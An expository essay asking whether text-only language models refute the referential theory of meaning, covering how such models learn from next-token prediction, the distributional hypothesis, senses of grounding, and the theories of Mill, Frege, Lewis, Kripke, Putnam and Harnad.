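# Whether Language Models Trained on Text Alone Refute the Referential Theory of Meaning

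## Text-only language models and the terms of the dispute

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Some of these models learn only from written text, without images, sound or a body. Such a model has never detected light of any colour, yet it uses "red" aptly. It writes that ripe strawberries are red, places red nearer to orange than to green, and explains why drivers stop at a red light. According to an old and widely held view, the word "red" has its meaning because it stands for a certain colour in the world. A referential theory of meaning is any view on which the meaning of words consists wholly or centrally in their relation to things. The fluency of text-only models seems to count against such theories, and some writers have concluded that words do not get their meaning from the world at all. Whether this follows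 depends on how the models learn, what they take in, and which question is being asked about them.

### How a model learns from text

Nearly everything a text-only model learns about "red" comes from next-token prediction. Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) gives the example of "highest", which a tokenizer may split into "high" and "est", while common words stay whole. Splitting keeps the vocabulary to a manageable size, which is about 128,000 tokens for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

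Every token has a fixed position in the vocabulary. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, describe how a token enters the model as a list of numbers as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's position and a 0 everywhere else. This list only identifies the token and contains no information about how the word sounds or what it stands for. The model replaces it with a much shorter list, the token's embedding, which has about 7,000 numbers in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Training adjusts these numbers from random starting values.

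A transformer, a type of neural network, then adjusts each embedding in a passage based on the others. "Bank" therefore gets a different list of numbers in a sentence about withdrawing money than in one about a swimmer and a river. The network uses these adjusted lists to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

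Suppose the passage so far is "She poured a cup of", the vocabulary has only three words, and the scores are 2 for "coffee", 1 for "tea" and −3 for "hammer". The probabilities are then about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. The prediction error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the text continues with "tea", the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.3. If the model had given "tea" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01.

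Calculus shows which way to move each score to shrink the loss. The right answer's score should rise by one minus its probability, and each wrong answer's score should fall by its probability. So "tea" should rise by 0.73, "coffee" should fall by 0.73, and "hammer" should hardly move. Training changes the scores by adjusting the weights, which are the network's adjustable numbers, including the embeddings. It calculates how each weight affects the scores and moves every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it does the same for the next token. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained this way on 33 trillion tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is always the token that comes next in the text.

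"Coffee" and "tea" are correct predictions in many of the same contexts, so training also pushes their embeddings toward each other. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) connect this to the distributional hypothesis in linguistics, which holds that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. The hypothesis goes back to Zellig Harris in 1954 and to J. R. Firth in 1957, whose slogan was "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

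The hypothesis has a modest reading and an ambitious one, which are easy to confuse. On the modest reading, words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts, so a word's contexts are good evidence of its meaning, whatever meaning is. A referential theorist can accept this, since people tend to use similar words when they talk about similar things. On the ambitious reading, a word's meaning *is* its place among other words, and nothing outside language is required. The essay *What Large Language Models Know* (2024) refers to the ambitious reading when it calls the hypothesis "a nonreferential approach to meaning". Van Duijn and colleagues state something close to it as fact when they write that words derive their meaning from their relationship to other words.

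Harris's own support is less certain. The essay quotes his claim that a distributional description "is complete without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning", which on its face is about how much linguists can describe without appealing to meaning. The practical success of embeddings supports the modest reading, but the ambitious one requires a further argument.

### Coffee, tea and hammer

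This example uses invented counts of how often each of three words occurs near each of three others in a small body of text.

| | near "drink" | near "cup" | near "nail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| tea | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| hammer | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a crude embedding, a list of three numbers. Researchers usually compare two such lists by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them when drawn as arrows from the same origin. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths, where each length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Because the counts are never negative, the result lies between 0 (no shared contexts) and 1 (the same contexts in the same proportions).

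For coffee and tea, the products add up to 10×8 + 8×7 + 0×0 = 136. The lengths are √164 and √113, about 12.81 and 10.63, and their product is about 136.1. Dividing 136 by this product gives a similarity of about 0.999. For coffee and hammer, the products add up to 0 + 8 + 0 = 8, the lengths are √164 and √82, and the similarity is about 0.07. The calculation therefore separates the two drinks from the tool without any contact with coffee itself.

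Real counts show the same pattern. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, "pie" appears near "cherry" 442 times and "computer" appears near it twice, and "strawberry" shows a similar pattern. Words can be close in distribution because they belong to the same topic or because they have similar meanings, and closeness alone does not show which. In one widely used set of embeddings, according to *What Large Language Models Know*, the nearest neighbours of "queen" include "princess", "crown" and "king".

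We can replace each word in the little corpus, everywhere it occurs, with an arbitrary string: "zilp" for coffee, "morv" for tea, "quandle" for hammer, "tase" for drink, "ib" for cup, and "frune" for nail. "Zilp" then occurs ten times near "tase" and eight times near "ib". The table holds the same nine numbers, so "zilp" still has a similarity of 0.999 to "morv" and 0.07 to "quandle". The formula uses only the counts, and replacing the words does not change them.

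The same is true of a full-sized model. It receives each token only as a position in a list, so shuffling the positions consistently throughout the training text leaves a learning problem of exactly the same form. A reader who saw only the relabelled corpus could work out that zilp and morv are alike and that quandles are different, but could not tell from these counts that zilp is a drink.

The relabelling shows that referents play no part in the computation, but they do help produce its input. The 10 and the 8 are what they are because people drink coffee, and drink it from cups. A corpus in which "zilp" replaces "coffee" records those habits just as faithfully. Coelho Mollo and Millière speak of the "imprint" that the world has left on language. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the perceived world one can recover from that imprint.

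### Which models learn from text alone

Much of the philosophical discussion developed around models such as GPT-3 and PaLM, which Coelho Mollo and Millière note were trained exclusively on text. Most of the best-known models of late 2026 were not trained on text alone. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both text and image input for every current Claude model. In the forum thread *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model on Artificial Analysis*, the programmer Simon Willison called text-only input "pretty uncommon these days" and said that all the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini models accept images.

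Some strong models still take only text, chiefly Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. One is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, points out that Z.ai keeps its vision models in a separate family. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2-FP8 Overview* also lists text as the only input type. DeepSeek-V4 appears to be text-only too. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents as the model's training material, and says it is still working on multimodal abilities, meaning the handling of images and other media.

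DeepSeek's next model was trained on images as well as text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into a grid of numerical features. Another component converts these features into lists of numbers of the same length as the word embeddings, and the main network processes both together. Images were included from the start of the language model's pretraining, so the token "red" and the features of a red patch could shape the same weights. Of the two models, only DeepSeek-V4 can therefore be used as evidence on whether text alone suffices.

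V4 writes well despite being trained only on text. In DeepSeek's comparison on everyday Chinese writing tasks, V4-Pro won 62.7 percent of the pairings against Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which won 34.1 percent. Competent everyday prose therefore does not seem to require training on images.

"Text alone" still needs careful handling, because a model that accepts only text as input may have been trained on other kinds of data, and developers disclose input types more readily than training data. The training text may also come partly from models that have processed images. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the common practice of training models partly on text written by larger "teacher" models, and a teacher may have learned from images. Such a teacher's description of a sunset, like a sighted person's, gives the new model no sensation, but it does pass on information obtained through perception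 or a machine's version of it. A text-only model therefore has no senses of its own but can still learn from data that depend on someone's senses.

### What human feedback and tools add

Next-token training produces a model that continues documents. Developers then train it further to answer questions, and some stages of this training change the model's relation to the world without giving it any sensory input.

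The mildest change is supervised finetuning, in which the model is still trained to predict text, but the text consists of example instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback goes further. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training adjusts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. The language model is now trained to produce answers that people approve of instead of text that resembles a document. Approval can depend on facts. If a rater marks down the sentence "Canberra is in New Zealand" because of where Canberra is, Canberra's location affects the model's weights through the rater's judgment. Coelho Mollo and Millière give such feedback a prominent place in their argument that some language models have states that are about the world. Raters can also prefer an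 answer because it is polite or well written, which weakens the influence of facts on training.

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the rater with a program that checks the answer and returns a reward of +1 or −1. This ties the model's output to an objective test of whether a solution is correct or a piece of code runs. It does little to connect words like "red" or "coffee" to their referents, because these programs don't check anything about colors or drinks.

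Tool use changes what reaches a model while people are using it. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. A text-only model can be part of such an agent. It can send a query to a search engine and receive this morning's news, or run a program and receive the error message. If it queries a weather station, the characters "31 °C" that come back are text, but they depend on the temperature outside. A model with tools can therefore receive information about present events, even though it perceives nothing. The purest case for the dispute is a text-only model that has been trained only on next-token prediction, with no later training on feedback and no tools. The chatbots people use differ from that case more than the phrase "trained only to predict text" suggests.

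### Reference, meaning, competence and grounding

*Reference* is the relation between an expression and what it stands for, its referent. "Paris" refers to Paris. *Meaning* is a wider and more contested notion. The word "and" plainly has a meaning, though it is hard to point to anything it stands for. Parties to the dispute also tend to define meaning in ways that assume their own theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define it as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which rules out any system without intentions before anyone has examined it. A neutral starting point is that an expression's meaning is whatever it contributes to what people say by using it. Theories of meaning are then competing accounts of what that contribution consists in.

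*Linguistic competence* here means the ability to produce and respond to language coherently and aptly, whatever explains that ability. Many linguists since Noam Chomsky have used "competence" for the knowledge that underlies performance, but in that sense, calling a model competent would already assume that it has such knowledge. Current text-only models are observed to be competent in the plain sense, but whether they grasp meaning is a matter of interpretation.

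*Grounding* causes the most confusion, because researchers use the word in at least five senses, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish. *Referential grounding* is whatever connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. *Sensorimotor grounding* connects concepts to perception and action, as when the concept of a football draws on how the pitch looks and how a kick feels. *Relational grounding* ties words to other words, as "bachelor" is tied to "unmarried". *Communicative grounding* is what two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other. *Epistemic grounding* links language to a store of information, such as a medical database.

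Text-only models have extensive relational grounding and, by definition, no sensorimotor grounding. The dispute is over whether they have referential grounding. A writer who infers from their lack of senses that they have no connection with the world is treating sensorimotor and referential grounding as the same thing, which needs its own argument.

### Three questions that come apart

When people are asked whether a language model "really means" what it writes, they answer at least three different questions. The first is whether its words refer, for example whether "Paris" stands for the city when a model outputs "Paris is in France". The second is whether its internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while producing text, are about anything. The third is whether the model understands what it writes.

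Ordinary cases show that the answers can differ. The word "Leeds" on a printed train timetable refers to Leeds, although the paper has no internal states that are about anything and understands nothing. A desert ant returning from foraging has an internal state that tracks the direction of its nest, but it has no words. Understanding seems to require more than having words that refer or internal states that are about something. A child can repeat "Grandpa has angina", and so say something about Grandpa's heart, with hardly any idea of what angina is.

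One may hold that the timetable's words refer only because people wrote and read them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this kind of meaning extrinsic, and contrast it with intrinsic meaning, which a system's states or outputs would have independently of any outside interpreter. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the view that a language model's outputs have only extrinsic meaning, because the model produces patterns and humans assign the meaning. On this view, "Paris" in a model's output can still refer to Paris, but only because human readers interpret it that way.

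Much of the literature fails to separate these questions. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a tendency toward two extremes, in which a model either merely manipulates meaningless forms or is suspected of something like human understanding. Both leave out the possibility that a model's words refer, or that its states track things, even though it understands nothing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* criticizes a related inference. It grants that models have systematic relations among their internal representations, but denies the conclusion that those relations amount to the kind of meaning found in human thought.

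Some writers address only one question. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the internal states and outputs of some models can be about the world, but explicitly take no position on whether the models understand anything. Gomes and Shyam discuss knowledge rather than grounding, and argue that one can know about things without having had direct causal contact with them.

The referential theory of meaning is about what makes words meaningful, so the question about words bears on it most directly. A text-only model would be a counterexample if its words had meaning but referred to nothing. A lack of senses or understanding would not by itself make the model a counterexample.

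## Referential theories of meaning, from naming to causal history

Referential theories disagree about how a word comes to refer to something and how much each speaker must contribute to this. In the simplest theory, a word's meaning is the thing it names. Philosophers have since rejected the idea that every word is a name, and many also deny that a speaker must know what determines a word's referent. The further a theory has moved from these two ideas, the less it is challenged by a fluent language model trained only on text.

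### Words as labels for things

In his *Confessions*, written around the year 400, Augustine recalled learning to speak by hearing words in their places in sentences and gradually working out which objects they signified. Ludwig Wittgenstein opens his *Philosophical Investigations* with this passage and finds in it a picture of language in which words name objects and sentences are combinations of names. This picture gives rise to the idea that a word's meaning is the object it stands for, which is the naming theory in its purest form. Wittgenstein adds that Augustine does not distinguish between kinds of word.

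John Stuart Mill argued in *Of Names*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), that names are names of things, not of our ideas of things. Someone who says that the sun is the cause of day is making a claim about the sun, not saying that thinking of the sun makes people think of day. The word "sun" must therefore name the sun itself.

Mill then separated what a name denotes from what it connotes. "White" denotes all white things, such as snow and paper, and connotes whiteness, the attribute that makes the word apply to them. Proper names only denote. Dartmouth may owe its name to its position at the mouth of the river Dart, but the town could keep the name if an earthquake moved the river, so the name does not signify that position. Mill compares a proper name to the chalk mark that a robber in the *Arabian Nights* makes on a house, which lets him find the house again but does not describe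 it.

Philosophers today often use "Millian" for the view that a name's meaning is its bearer. The Logic Museum's *Mill on Connotation*, which reprints the relevant passage from Mill, points out that he instead thought that proper names strictly have no meaning, and that meaning lies in connotation.

The naming theory fits many words poorly. Mill treats "virtue" as the name of an attribute, and one could treat "justice" the same way. That preserves the theory, but nobody can point to an attribute of this kind, so someone has to explain how a word became attached to it. "If" is harder, because no object or attribute is a plausible referent. Number words raise a similar problem. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (Hauptli, 2014) discusses Wittgenstein's example of a customer who hands a shopkeeper a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper can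 look up "red" on a chart of colour samples, but for "five" he counts, and nothing in the shop is the referent of "five".

### The morning star, the evening star and Pegasus

Names are also a problem for the theory, as the German logician Gottlob Frege showed in 1892. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to the planet Venus. If the meaning of an expression is the thing it refers to, the two have the same meaning, and swapping one for the other should never change the meaning of a sentence. But "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "The morning star is the evening star" reports an astronomical discovery. A person who understands both sentences can accept the first and doubt the second.

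Mill held that "Tully is Cicero", which contains two names for one Roman orator, conveys only that both names are marks for the same object. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Language and logic*, this makes such identities merely verbal, since the only information in them is about the names. That may be right for a schoolchild who learns that Cicero was also called Tully, but it is hard to believe about the discovery that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus. Astronomers who spoke another language, with other names for the two, could have made the same discovery without learning anything about English.

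Empty names are a separate difficulty for the naming theory. People understand the sentence "Pegasus does not exist" and know that it is true. But Pegasus, the winged horse of Greek myth, does not exist, so on the naming theory "Pegasus" has no meaning and the sentence would be nonsense.

Frege repaired the theory by giving expressions a *sense* as well as a reference. An expression's sense is the way it presents its referent. "The morning star" presents Venus as a bright body visible before sunrise, and "the evening star" presents it as one visible after sunset. Astronomers discovered that both senses lead to the same planet. "Pegasus" can have a sense without a referent. Frege thought that different people could grasp the same sense, unlike a private mental image. In his analogy of viewing the moon through a telescope, the moon is the referent, the image inside the telescope, which anyone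 can look at, is the sense, and the image on the retina is a person's own idea.

According to *Frege's theory of sense*, a set of lecture notes, Frege thought that a speaker can understand an expression by grasping its sense, without knowing its reference. For example, anyone who knows English understands "the heaviest fish in Lake Geneva", although nobody knows which fish that is.

### Working out when a sentence is true

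A theory of meaning also has to explain how words combine. "Porky, grunting" just lists a pig and an activity, so it is neither true nor false, whereas "Porky grunts" is one or the other. Truth-conditional semantics starts from this difference. It holds that the meaning of a sentence is, at least in large part, its truth conditions, or how the world must be for the sentence to be true. The meaning of a word is then whatever it contributes to the truth conditions of sentences.

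David Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, illustrates his approach with a toy vocabulary that includes the names "Porky" and "Petunia" and the verb "grunts". A simplified version of the method needs two assignments and a rule:

1. "Porky" refers to Porky, a certain pig.
2. "Grunts" refers to a function that takes any thing and returns *true* if that thing grunts and *false* if it does not.
3. To find the value of a name followed by a verb of this kind, apply the verb's function to the name's referent.

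By rule 3, "Porky grunts" is true exactly when the function for "grunts" returns *true* for the referent of "Porky". By assignment 1, that referent is Porky. By assignment 2, the function returns *true* for Porky exactly when Porky grunts. So "Porky grunts" is true exactly when Porky grunts.

The result looks empty because the sentence under study and the explanation are both in English. The same steps show that the German sentence "Porky grunzt" is true exactly when Porky grunts, which is informative to a reader who knows no German. The method also yields truth conditions for sentences that nobody has ever written, using a finite list of words and rules.

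"If" can contribute a rule for computing the value of a whole sentence from the values of its parts, so it no longer needs a referent of the kind a name has. In the simplest version, taken from logic, "If Porky grunts, Petunia grunts" is false when Porky grunts and Petunia does not, and true otherwise. The table applies this rule to the four possible situations.

| Who grunts | "Porky grunts" | "Petunia grunts" | "If Porky grunts, Petunia grunts" |
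|---|---|---|---|
| both | true | true | true |
| Porky only | true | false | false |
| Petunia only | false | true | true |
| neither | false | false | true |

Whether the English "if" follows this rule exactly is debated, but the example shows how a word can have a precise meaning without naming anything.

The table also shows that a sentence's meaning is more than its truth value in the actual situation. If both pigs happen to be grunting, "Porky grunts" and "Petunia grunts" are both true, but they differ in meaning, as a comparison of their whole columns shows. Lewis calls the truth value of a sentence its *extension*, and uses the same word for the thing a name refers to. He calls the pattern across possible situations an *intension*, which is a function from situations to extensions. His situations specify a possible state of the world along with a time, a place, a speaker and an audience,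 among other things, because the truth of "I am Porky" depends on who is speaking.

Intensions can handle words that the naming theory cannot. "Alleged" does not name a set of alleged things, and an alleged Communist need not be a Communist. Lewis therefore treats the adjective as a function that turns the intension of "Communist" into the intension of "alleged Communist". For "Pegasus" he allows a function that is undefined for the actual world but may pick out a horse in other possible worlds. He did not think that intensions were the whole of meaning, because all logical truths are true in every situation and so have the same intension, and he thought it absurd to conclude that they all mean the same thing.

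Lewis contrasted his approach with that of linguists such as Jerrold Katz and Paul Postal, who described meaning by assigning words and sentences combinations of "semantic markers". They might analyse "bachelor" as HUMAN, ADULT, MALE and UNMARRIED. Lewis called the language of these markers "Markerese" and objected that the markers are only more symbols. A person could learn to translate every English sentence into Markerese without knowing the conditions under which any of them would be true. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics," he wrote, and he remarked that translation into Latin might serve as well. The analysis of "bachelor" seems informative because readers already understand the words in capitals. A list that pairs "coffee" with "zilp" and "tea" with "morv" is just as good a translation scheme, but it would not help anyone who understood neither vocabulary.

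Lewis aimed this complaint at theories meant to explain what sentences mean, which he kept apart from claims about speakers, so it does not apply directly to language models, even though they also convert symbols into other symbols. He distinguished two tasks. The first is to describe a language as an abstract system that connects symbols with aspects of the world. The second is to describe the psychological and social facts that make a particular system the one a population uses. The derivation about Porky belongs to the first task, because it stipulates that "Porky" refers to a certain pig without explaining what makes that assignment right for any actual community. Philosophers call the study of what makes such assignments right *metasemantics*.

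### How a name reaches people who have never met its bearer

*Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, another set of lecture notes, states the metasemantic puzzle using "Hesperus", an old name for Venus as the evening star. Nobody physically labelled the planet, yet people who have never seen it and know hardly anything about it can use the name to refer to it. The traditional answer, associated with Frege and Bertrand Russell, is that speakers connect a description with each name, and the name refers to whatever fits the description. "Aristotle" might refer to whoever was the last great philosopher of antiquity.

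Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that the description theory gets ordinary cases wrong. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose an unknown man called Schmidt had really found the proof. According to the description theory, these people would be referring to Schmidt whenever they used the name "Gödel". Kripke thinks they would clearly still be referring to Gödel and would have a false belief about him.

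Kripke also gives a real example. Some people know of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms for arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually discovered. Their mistake does not make "Peano" refer to Dedekind. Changing the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the axioms" does not help, because if everybody used the name that way, each speaker would rely on the others to determine whom it refers to, and nobody would have done so.

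Kripke's alternative begins with an initial baptism, in which parents name a baby, or an astronomer points at a star and names it. Others pick up the name in conversation and pass it on, until it reaches people who have never met its bearer. A man who has heard of the physicist Richard Feynman in the marketplace may be unable to explain any of Feynman's theories or distinguish him from another physicist, Murray Gell-Mann. He still refers to Feynman, because a chain of communication leads from his use of the name back to Feynman.

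The chain determines what a name refers to even when the speaker doesn't know about it or is wrong about it. Kripke imagines someone who learned "Cicero" from people talking about the Roman orator but wrongly remembers hearing it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. The speaker still refers to the orator, because the actual chain leads back to him.

A causal chain is not enough to fix a name's reference, however. Kripke adds that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they learned it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, their use of the name is causally connected to the emperor but does not refer to him. "Santa Claus" may trace back to a historical saint, but children who use the name today probably do not refer to that saint. Kripke suggests that this may be because speakers failed to keep the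 reference fixed.

Kripke's intention condition relies on the notion of intending to keep a reference, which he takes for granted. His account therefore does not explain reference without presupposing it, and he calls it a "better picture" rather than a theory. It is disputed whether language models have such intentions, and so whether they meet the condition.

A baptism need not involve seeing the thing named. Kripke's example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbits of other planets. If someone named it before anyone had observed it, they fixed the name's reference with a description instead of the usual pointing. The description only picks out the planet and does not become the meaning of its name, so later speakers could forget the irregularities and still refer to Neptune.

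In the last lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke extends the account to words for kinds of things. He imagines people introducing "gold" as a word for the substance that makes up almost all of a certain sample. The word then passes from speaker to speaker, as a name does, so people who have seen little or no gold can use it to refer to gold.

We pick out light by its effect on our eyes, but "light" does not mean "whatever affects our eyes", because there could be light in a world where everyone was blind. Kripke writes that a blind man who uses the word refers to the same phenomenon as everyone else, though he may have lost so much that we would want to say he has a different concept. Kripke takes a similar view of "yellow" and suggests it could extend to "red". On this account, someone can refer to red without ever having seen it, though this may affect how well they understand the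 word.

This account revives Frege's puzzle. Kripke holds that a name refers to the same thing in every possible situation in which it refers to anything. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", the old name for the morning star, therefore have the same referent in all those situations, so they have the same intension. Kripke distinguishes what is necessarily true from what people can know without investigation, which explains how the identity could be both necessary and a discovery. This distinction does not explain how the two names differ for people who have not yet made the discovery, so a defender of the causal chain may still need something like Frege's senses.

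### Twin Earth, elms and beeches

Hilary Putnam (1973) attacked two assumptions that philosophers had long held together. One is that to know a word's meaning is to be in a certain psychological state. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it is true of. If both hold, two people in the same psychological state must use a word for the same things.

Putnam's counterexample is a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid whose long chemical formula he abbreviates to XYZ, instead of H₂O. At ordinary temperatures the two liquids look and taste alike, and people on Twin Earth also call theirs "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry. An Earth speaker, Oscar, and his duplicate on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings, yet Oscar's word applied to H₂O and his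 duplicate's to XYZ. Since nothing in their minds differed, something outside them must have made the difference. The view that reference depends partly on environment, history and community is called *externalism*.

Putnam argues that someone who points to a glass and explains "this is water" intends the word for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and that it may take generations to find out what counts as the same liquid. He is replying to the objection that in 1750 "water" covered any clear, drinkable liquid, and so applied to both substances. He makes the same point with Archimedes and a metal that passes every ancient test for gold. If Archimedes had watched it behave unlike his other gold when melted, he would have begun to doubt that it was gold, which suggests that he had never used the word merely for things that pass the tests.

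Chemistry does not always settle what a word refers to, though. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and Putnam accepts that if XYZ had been plentiful on Earth too, there would have been two kinds of water. He also grants that the similarities that matter depend on people's interests.

Another response accepts the story but resists the conclusion. The two Oscars share something that one could call the meaning of "water", and it has a different extension in each place. Most people would say that "I" works this way, with one meaning but a different referent for each speaker. Putnam considers this option but rejects it for words like "water", preferring to count the extension as part of the meaning. Twin Earth is strong evidence that a speaker's psychological state does not determine reference, but one can accept that without using the word "meaning" as Putnam does.

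In his next example, Putnam says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same. Yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, and when he says "beech" he refers to beeches. Since his concepts are the same, the difference in reference must come from other people, some of whom can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people have reason to buy, wear or discuss gold, but only a few need to be able to test it, and the rest rely on them. Similarly, someone who cannot distinguish the mushroom varieties named in the New Statesman (2025) can still use "chanterelle" to refer to chanterelles.

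Externalism is one of the most influential referential theories, so a claim about language models that leaves it out is incomplete. The magazine quotes the philosopher Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." That exaggerates the agreement, since some philosophers still hold that the two Oscars share a kind of meaning.

### What each theory asks of a speaker

The naming theory seems the most likely to require perception. Mill wrote that a name tells us that a statement concerns the individual thing "with which we were previously acquainted". If acquaintance means having seen the thing, then a system without senses cannot use proper names as Mill understood them, and its fluency with them counts against the theory. But Mill's own examples suggest a looser requirement. When someone points out York to a visitor, the visitor can connect the city with its Minster because of what he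 has previously heard about York. So some of what a person knows about a name's bearer can come from other people's words. The bare claim that a word's meaning is its referent does not specify how a speaker must be related to that referent, so it makes no definite prediction without an account of that relation.

On Frege's theory, a speaker must grasp a word's sense to understand it. If senses are descriptions, text is full of them, and a text-only system can connect "Venus" with "the second planet from the sun" as reliably as most people do. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, sets out to analyse models in these terms. But the words "planet" and "sun" need senses as well, and if every sense is a description in other words, the explanation is circular or never ends. A Fregean who thinks that perception has to break the circle will predict that a system without perception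 cannot understand these words, however well it uses them, while one who allows some other way out has no reason to predict this.

Lewis presents truth-conditional semantics as a description of languages, separate from the study of the people who use them, so it sets no requirements for individual speakers. Many philosophers add that understanding a sentence means knowing its truth conditions. Speakers must then have this knowledge, but they need not get it by observing the facts in question. For example, people know how the world must have been for "It rained here ten thousand years ago today" to be true, although none of them was there to see it.

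Kripke requires even less knowledge. The man in the market place only has to belong to the chain of communication and intend to keep the name's reference. He does not need to recognise Feynman, describe him uniquely or remember who mentioned him. Since the theory does not require sensory perception either, fluent use of "Feynman" by a system that has never seen anyone is no evidence against it. On this theory, whether the system refers to Feynman depends on whether it counts as a link in the chain.

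Putnam does set a minimum for having acquired a word. Someone who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger has not acquired "tiger". English speakers must know that tigers are typically striped, but for "elm" they need to know little more than that elms are common deciduous trees. Text contains plenty of this kind of information. Putnam also writes that speakers must be able to tell tigers from leopards. Although this sounds more like a test of eyesight, a blind person who knows that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots hardly lacks the word "tiger". In any case, the minimum does not determine what the word refers to. In Putnam's view, someone who knew only that tigers are physical objects and asked for a tiger would still be using the word to refer to tigers.

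For both Kripke and Putnam, a speaker can refer to a thing without perceiving it, but only if somebody was once in contact with it or at least identified it by its effects, as astronomers did with Neptune. Their theories would face a serious problem if "elm" had its ordinary meaning in a community where nobody, past or present, had any connection with elms. A text-only model is not such a case, because its training text comes largely from people who live among elms and drink coffee. But the aardvark example shows that a causal link with earlier speakers does not guarantee that a word keeps their reference, so externalism alone does not settle whether the model's words refer.

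## Theories that tie meaning to perception and action

Kripke and Putnam let speakers rely on other people's contact with the things they talk about. Other theories hold that words mean something to a person or a machine only if at least some of those words connect with that speaker's own perception and action. A text-only model cannot meet this condition, so its fluency challenges these theories more than it challenges Kripke's or Putnam's.

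### The Chinese–Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more Chinese characters. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it with difficulty, much as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts with the help of their own language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who would go from definition to definition without ever finding out what any word stood for. A reader of the relabelled corpus of zilps and morvs has the same difficulty. The *symbol grounding problem* is how symbols can have meaning for the system that uses them, and not only for the people who interpret its output.

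Harnad built on the Chinese Room argument, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand Chinese either. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Searle also directed his argument at neural networks, whereas Harnad directed his only at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, so Harnad's 1990 argument does not directly cover them. But the dictionary is useless to the beginner because it contains only words, and so does a body of text, whatever kind of program reads it. Several authors have extended the problem beyond symbolic AI for reasons like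 this, according to *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022).

Harnad used horses to illustrate his proposed solution to the problem. Someone who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, and can compare these copies to judge how alike two horses look. The copies aren't enough to recognise a horse, because they blend into those of mules and donkeys. The person also has to learn, by trial and error, which features reliably separate horses from everything they might confuse with horses. A neural network could learn these features. The name "horse" then attaches to the detector for these features, and the name "stripes" attaches to another detector. A person who then learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes could identify a zebra at first sight, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words.

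The senses therefore have to supply only a base vocabulary, and verbal definition can supply the rest. Harnad thought meaning required more than a sensory link, since a camera image of a horse does not mean "horse". He also required that the names combine into statements and that the system be able to tell apart, identify and describe the things its words refer to.

### How few words would need grounding

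Harnad and his colleagues later calculated how small the base vocabulary could be. They treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word used in a definition to the word it defines, and left out grammatical words such as "if" and "the". An invented dictionary of six words shows how the method works:

- big: not small
- small: not big
- animal: a creature
- creature: an animal
- mouse: a small animal
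- elephant: a big animal

No definition here uses "mouse" or "elephant", so a learner can leave them until last. The researchers call the other four words the *Kernel*. These words form two circles of definitions, "big" with "small" and "animal" with "creature", and a learner who knows neither word in a circle cannot learn them by looking them up. A learner who already knows "big" and "animal" can work out the remaining four words, including "mouse" and "elephant". The smallest grounding set has two words, because knowing only one would leave the other circle closed. There are four such sets, since either word from each circle will do.

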